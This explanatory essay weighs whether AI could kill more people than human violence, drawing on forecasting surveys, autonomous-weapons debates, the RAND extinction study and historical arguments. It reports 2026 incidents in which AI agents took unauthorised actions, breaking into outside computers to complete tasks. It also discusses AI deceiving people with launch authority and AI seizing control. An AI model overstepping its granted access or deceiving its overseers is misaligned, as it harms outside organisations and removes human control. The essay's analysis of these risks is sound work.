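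The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk depended partly on slow AI progress, so it deserves less trust than it did in 2022. But solving olympiad problems ten years earlier than forecast doesn't make an AI system more likely to cause extinction, and many superforecasters doubted that even very capable AI would do so. Over all the questions that could be checked, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants with better short-term records were about as worried about AI in the long run as those with worse records.

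AI researchers gave higher numbers in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite its most alarming result, that just over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of people losing control of AI and ending up extinct or severely and permanently disempowered. The median answer to that question was 10%, compared with 5% for two other versions that did not mention control. All three versions counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone who expected AI to take over and leave everybody alive would also have given a high number.

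The same survey gives good reason not to take such answers too literally. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions are nearly the same.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or one every 67 years, if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists expected this to happen after 2030, but when the institute had the test run, a model that OpenAI had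 released in April 2025 already matched the virologists.

The specialists also thought that tighter control of AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back to about 0.4%. They underestimated AI progress, but the higher risk estimate may be too high. It assumes that success on a written test carries over to the laboratory, yet in the later trial with beginners, access to AI models made no clear difference. A catastrophe would also kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

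### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are the most widely quoted.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

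An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, so Ord's figure for AI is not an estimate of deaths. That explains part of the difference between his figure and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it can't easily explain the difference for engineered pandemics, where his figure is more than 300 times theirs. Ord says that his numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the difference for engineered pandemics is about a hundred times larger than that.

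Ord's estimates are more useful for ranking the risks than for their exact probabilities. Ord, the experts and the superforecasters all consider AI more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity. They may have influenced one another, since most people who think about this question have read the same few books. Still, the ranking stayed the same when changes of method shifted the estimates by a factor of ten or more.

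### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a track record as weather forecasts can. A weather forecaster can look back at hundreds of days given a 10% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was several percent. When it showed others a scale with familiar unlikely events for comparison, the median fell below one in a million. Such a large difference strongly suggests that neither group had a firm opinion before being asked.

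The forecasts can still show what a comparison between AI and human violence depends on. Suppose that each extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and every other catastrophe exactly a tenth as many. Averaged over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' estimates for AI then imply about 580,000 expected deaths a year, and the experts' about 4.1 million. Nuclear war counts as human violence. It adds about 490,000 expected deaths a year by the superforecasters' estimates, or 1.4 million by the experts', to the roughly 700,000 people who now die each year from homicide and organised violence.

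| Expected deaths a year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 million | 4.1 million |
| Human violence, including nuclear war | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |

The superforecasters' estimates imply that human violence is about twice as deadly as AI, while the experts' estimates imply the reverse. More than three-quarters of the experts' total for AI comes from the 3% chance they gave to extinction. If they had put that chance at 1%, their totals for AI and human violence would have been nearly equal.

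## Arguments over whether AI could kill more people than humans do

Forecasts of deaths from AI vary widely, mostly because forecasters accept different arguments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts experts' fears into two groups: people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call these misuse and misalignment, and expect most real cases to combine several causes. Sceptics often answer both fears by pointing out that people have carried out every mass killing so far.

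### AI weapons in human hands

In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Deaths from such weapons would still count as human violence, so the argument is that AI would let people kill more people than they do now. This argument has five premises.

1. One person can direct many weapons.

A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole country to support them. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, contrasts this with a million autonomous weapons, which a few people could buy and program. He calls a weapon "scalable" if having more of it is enough to do more damage. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, uses the same idea to define a weapon of mass destruction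 as one with which a single person can directly kill many people without an army or similar support. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn (2020) compares swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by how much harm they can do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. He finds that swarms could do enough harm to qualify as weapons of mass destruction. He also finds that armed, fully autonomous swarms, which move and choose targets by themselves, can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Although these swarms kill with ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation, he concludes that they are weapons of mass destruction, but less lethal than the traditional kinds. The label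 has legal consequences because treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space without defining them.

Kallenborn's test of harm is too easy to pass. He points out that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would exceed any threshold for mass casualties, but so would 10,000 bombers with crews. The difference, as Russell says, is the number of people needed. That number stays small only if the weapons choose their own targets, since one operator can't watch thousands of video feeds. No army has shown that it can do this in combat. Kallenborn notes in his article for the Modern War Institute that Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, but nobody was jamming them or shooting at them. Ukrainian units that use swarm software usually fly three to eight.

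The few people Russell describes would also depend on the thousands who built the weapons. As with the Hiroshima bomb, the number of deaths per participant depends on whether factory workers count as participants. But he is right that far fewer people would have to agree to the killing itself.

2. The weapons do not refuse orders.

In *Killer robots*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that anyone who wanted to wage war used to have to persuade, train, feed and pay soldiers. He writes that autonomous weapons will not hesitate to commit atrocities, even genocide. Russell adds that nobody can bribe such weapons or beg them for mercy.

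Few people refuse to kill either, which weakens this premise. At Józefów, only 10% to 20% of the policemen assigned to shoot avoided it, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide found at least 175,000 people willing to attack. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing and went to prison. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. In Romania that December, the army changed sides and the dictator fled the same day. Refusal seems to save many lives only when it spreads through an army, which is most likely when a ruler orders soldiers to shoot their compatriots. Obedient machines would therefore make more difference to a dictator facing a revolt than to an invader whose soldiers are already willing to kill.

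The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that machines could behave better than soldiers. His 2013 paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists reasons soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in killing. A robot need not feel anger or fear, and it can hold its fire when unsure of a target because it doesn't have to protect itself. It could use more sensors than a person can, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as Arkin says the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. A robot could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

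Arkin expects machines to eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". Elsewhere, Arkin recommends using such machines only for limited purposes, such as countering snipers, guarding the border between the two Koreas and clearing rooms. The last of these is questionable because the people in a room may well be a family.

Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, replies that nobody knows how to build an ethical robot, and that someone could hack one even if it existed. He also cites leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by American drone strikes were not the intended targets. People made the final decision in those strikes, and he expects computers to do much worse. But the figure comes from five months of one campaign in Afghanistan, and it supports Arkin's low opinion of human judgement as much as it supports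 Walsh's case against machines.

Kallenborn makes a better technical objection, that a robot's freedom from anger and bias is useful only if its judgement is otherwise close to a person's. He quotes one critic, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who suggested in 2012 that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. But Ukraine's Saker Scout can already identify 64 types of military target. Recognising a truck is still much easier than deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer, or whether a soldier on the ground is wounded and no longer a lawful target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who reviews the dispute in *Robots and respect*, thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, though he still finds it ethically troubling.

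Russell's objection would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. He argues that Arkin assumes armies would use robots only in situations where they now use soldiers, which is like assuming that cruise missiles would be used only where spears once were. He also finds it inconsistent to say that well-trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would be an improvement, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to use robots unlawfully.

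The death counts support Russell. One-sided violence killed 76,500 people in 2025, and more accurate or calmer attackers would not have spared them, because the attackers meant to kill civilians. A robot could have saved them only by refusing the order, and the force that took El Fasher probably would not have bought robots that would refuse.

3. The weapons are cheaper and easier to obtain than nuclear arms.

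A nuclear bomb requires skilled physicists, material that few countries can make and the resources of a state. Walsh says autonomous weapons need none of these. Aguirre estimates that small armed drones could cost $100 each if mass-produced. He doubles this to allow for delivery and assumes that half of them would kill someone, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He puts the cost of a single nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development. He estimates that a 100-kiloton strike on central San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people.

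The 50% success rate looks too high. Ukraine appears to use about 13 drones for each Russian soldier killed or wounded. At that rate and Aguirre's prices, causing 100,000 casualties would cost $260 million and take 1.3 million drones, nearly as many small drones as Ukraine launches in three months. An attack on unprepared civilians might take fewer. But a country that already has nuclear weapons might not save any money per death by using drones instead. A country without them would avoid billions of dollars in development costs, as well as the inspections and sanctions that a nuclear programme attracts.

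Supply is more of an obstacle for terrorists than for states. A group could easily buy a few hundred drones, but hundreds of thousands would require factories or a government willing to sell. Kallenborn also expects groups without state backing to find it especially hard to make drones coordinate. When he wrote, the closest thing to a real swarm attack was a January 2018 raid on two Russian bases in Syria with 13 armed drones made of plywood and tape. Russia said it had stopped all the drones and no one was injured, while the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher. Kallenborn could not confirm either account.

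Low prices alone do not lead to high death tolls. A machete costs far less than a drone, yet most countries have many machetes that nobody uses to kill.

4. The weapons make war less costly to start.

Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argues that the expense and loss of life in war have sometimes kept governments from fighting, and that cheap, uncrewed weapons would weaken this restraint. Remotely piloted drones offer some evidence. The United States carried out about 430 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that they killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people. An American president would be unlikely to send soldiers on that many raids into a country with which the United States was not at war. The strikes still killed few people compared with a conventional war.

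Aguirre's greater fear is escalation. He accepts that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives, but argues that even a slight increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this. Suppose a war fought by people kills *H* soldiers and has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *N* people. Robots save all the soldiers but raise the probability by *d*. The expected deaths are then

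with soldiers: *H* + *pN*

with robots: (*p* + *d*)*N*

Robots cause more deaths than they prevent if *dN* is greater than *H*. If the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an increase of more than one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war is enough. For a war that would kill 500,000 soldiers, the increase would have to exceed one in 2,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally if robots make nuclear war less likely. Lowering the probability by one in 20,000 would save another 50,000 lives on average, as many as the soldiers the robots replaced. This could happen if leaders feel less pressure to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the deaths of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he called off a strike because killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to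 the loss of a drone.

On the other side, Jones cites a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Aguirre argues that a weapon that fights other autonomous weapons has to be unpredictable, or the enemy will exploit its patterns, and has to react faster than people can follow. As a result, two such forces could start a battle before either government knew about it. This is plausible, but one wargame and one incident are far too little evidence to show whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower the chance of nuclear war.

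5. Defences lag behind.

If attack is much easier than defence, a country can't protect itself even with better technology than its enemy. Aguirre thinks attack may have this advantage with weapons that hunt people. Kallenborn is less sure. He expects states to develop counter-drone systems and perhaps to "just hang nets everywhere" if swarms become common. He also thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent, because an enemy can defend against them in many ways, whereas nuclear weapons are much harder to stop.

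The war in Ukraine suggests that the advantage shifts repeatedly between attackers and defenders. Jamming stopped many drones until pilots found ways around it, and both armies have covered roads with nets. In the simulation by Clark and colleagues, a modest difference in the range of a defending swarm's weapons could determine whether it held out or failed completely.

Soldiers at the front learn about new weapons quickly because they face them every day. A city at peace has no nets or jammers, and its residents are not used to watching for drones, so a first large attack on civilians could kill far more people than later ones. The number of drones, their range and the number of people indoors would still limit the death toll.

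### AI systems as killers in their own right

In a September 2026 post that Axios quotes, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote of AI, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." On this view, AI systems could kill enormous numbers of people without anyone ordering them to. Human violence kills about 700,000 people a year, or roughly one in every 12,000 people alive, so AI systems could become deadlier than people are now without causing extinction.

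1. An AI system could become capable of mass killing.

Grey and Segerie argue that the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. A system that writes good software could write software that copies itself, and one that understands what people want could learn to manipulate them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion from such abilities. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world. An AI that does very well in tests has little power until organisations connect it to important systems, and organisations have reason to hold back until it has proved reliable in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that controlling AI doesn't require someone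 cleverer than the AI. Ordinary engineering measures such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs can work even if nobody understands everything the system does.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is convincing for power stations and chemical plants, where regulators and engineers are slow to accept changes. It is less convincing for software, which can spread very quickly. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most of those people use it for small tasks, and that handing over important decisions takes much longer. But competing companies, or armies at war, may hand over those decisions before a system has been shown to be reliable.

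2. An AI system might have a goal that leads it to kill.

An AI system could kill people without hating them. Its goal might differ from what its makers wanted because they described it badly, or because training rewarded something slightly different. Killing people, or letting them die, could then be a side effect of pursuing that goal or a way to stop them from interfering. The weak point in this argument is the step from a slightly wrong goal to one that calls for mass killing. Most of the wrong goals people have found in AI systems so far involve things like cheating to get a high score.

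In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks largely on their own, took unauthorised actions. Some broke into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. The agents seem to have taken these actions to complete the tasks they had been given. In some cases, human errors in setting up the tests also contributed. The reported harm was digital, and there is no evidence that anyone was physically hurt.

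These incidents are good evidence that an agent can go beyond its instructions in pursuit of a goal, and that its developer may not notice at once. They also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them. They are not evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, and breaking into a computer to finish a task is much less extreme than killing people to do so. The developers also stopped the agents and tightened their controls afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Fixing problems afterwards would be less reassuring if the first serious failure killed people.

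3. An AI system would have the physical means to kill.

The most detailed test of this premise is a 2025 RAND study, which its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, summarises in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", and expected to find none. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

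Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 that exist. People are too numerous and too spread out. Burning cities would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but that the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report could neither establish that pathogens were an extinction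 threat nor rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world produces more plastic than that each year, but an industry on anything like that scale would be very hard to hide.

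In all three cases, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, both conceal its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that it would fail if it didn't meet all four conditions. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets them, perhaps by accident. The agents of 2026 showed no sign of aiming at extinction, and their break-ins gave them access to computers but not to weapons or factories.

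The study is more reassuring about extinction than about death tolls. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors would not count as extinction under RAND's test, but it would still kill more than seven billion people. An AI might not need control of the weapons to start such a war, since it could deceive the people with the authority to launch them. The deaths would then result partly from a human decision, but one that nobody would have made without the deception.

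Critics of the study say an AI that had already taken over the world would not need a quick method of killing. It could hunt down isolated communities over decades, by whatever means it liked. Conquerors rarely have to kill everyone to take over a country. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The critics also say a system much smarter than people might not limit itself to the three threats RAND chose.

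They are right that time would make extinction easier, but their reply assumes that the AI has already done the hardest part, which is taking control. Germany held the Netherlands with soldiers, police and the cooperation of Dutch officials. An AI would also need human followers, or enough robots to replace them. If it relied on people to run its power stations, killing them all would shut it down, so it would still need to be able to operate without humans, as RAND says. Having control also would not give it a reason to kill anyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could take and keep control of the world. RAND did not test this, and the danger from methods that have not been thought of yet cannot be measured.

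Autonomous weapons could make it much easier for an AI system to obtain the physical means to kill. A system that broke into the network controlling a large drone fleet would have weapons without needing soldiers, who might refuse its orders. Russell warned in 2016 that a cyberattack could change the balance between robot armies overnight, though he was thinking of attacks by people. Armies can reduce this danger by keeping weapons off shared networks or requiring a person to arm each one, but both precautions reduce the speed and numbers that make the weapons attractive.

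### The argument from history

Vermeer ends his account of the RAND study by saying that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". Many sceptics go further and argue, from two premises, that people will remain the greater danger.

1. People have done all the mass killing so far.

The claim that only humans have committed mass killing is true if the term means killing many people on purpose. Diseases have killed as many people as the worst wars, but without anyone intending it. The claim is true partly because nothing else has been able to decide to kill. The historical record therefore can't show whether people would choose to kill more often than AI systems would.

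The record also leaves out killings that people decided against. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Nobody knows whether they would have launched an attack if he had reported the missiles as real. A machine in his place might have passed on the warning, or it might have detected the error sooner.

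2. Whoever has done all the killing so far will remain the greater danger.

Someone using the same reasoning in 1944 would have dismissed nuclear weapons because they had never killed anyone, while rifles, shells, bombs and hunger were killing millions of people a year. By the end of 1945, two nuclear bombs had killed more than 100,000 people. Aguirre points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis, when far more people could have died in a few days, came less than 20 years after the first nuclear test.

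Defenders of the argument can reply that people built those bombs and decided to drop them. If the argument claims only that people will make the decisions, the example of 1944 doesn't refute it. But that claim can't be used to predict how many people will die, because someone with a nuclear weapon can kill vastly more people than someone with a rifle. The same applies to autonomous weapons used by people. The reply is even less useful for an AI system that acts on its own, because no nuclear bomb has ever chosen its own target, so the history of bombs can't show what would happen if one could.

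The example of 1944 does not prove that AI will be as dangerous as its critics fear, because people have also greatly overestimated new weapons. In 1937 British planners expected 60 days of German bombing to kill 600,000 people, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War. The planners had extrapolated from a few First World War air raids, whereas the scientists building the atomic bomb in 1944 had measured how its materials behaved and could calculate roughly how much energy it would release. Forecasts about AI are more like the planners' forecast, because nobody can yet calculate what a more capable system would do.

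The short record of AI agents can't settle the matter either. If the chance that an AI system will commit a mass killing of its own accord is the same each year, three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above 63% a year. By the same calculation, the 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack rule out a chance above about 3.6% a year. At that rate, another attack would still be more likely than not within two decades. And if AI systems keep becoming more capable, the chance of a mass killing will change, so even a much longer record would be a poor guide.
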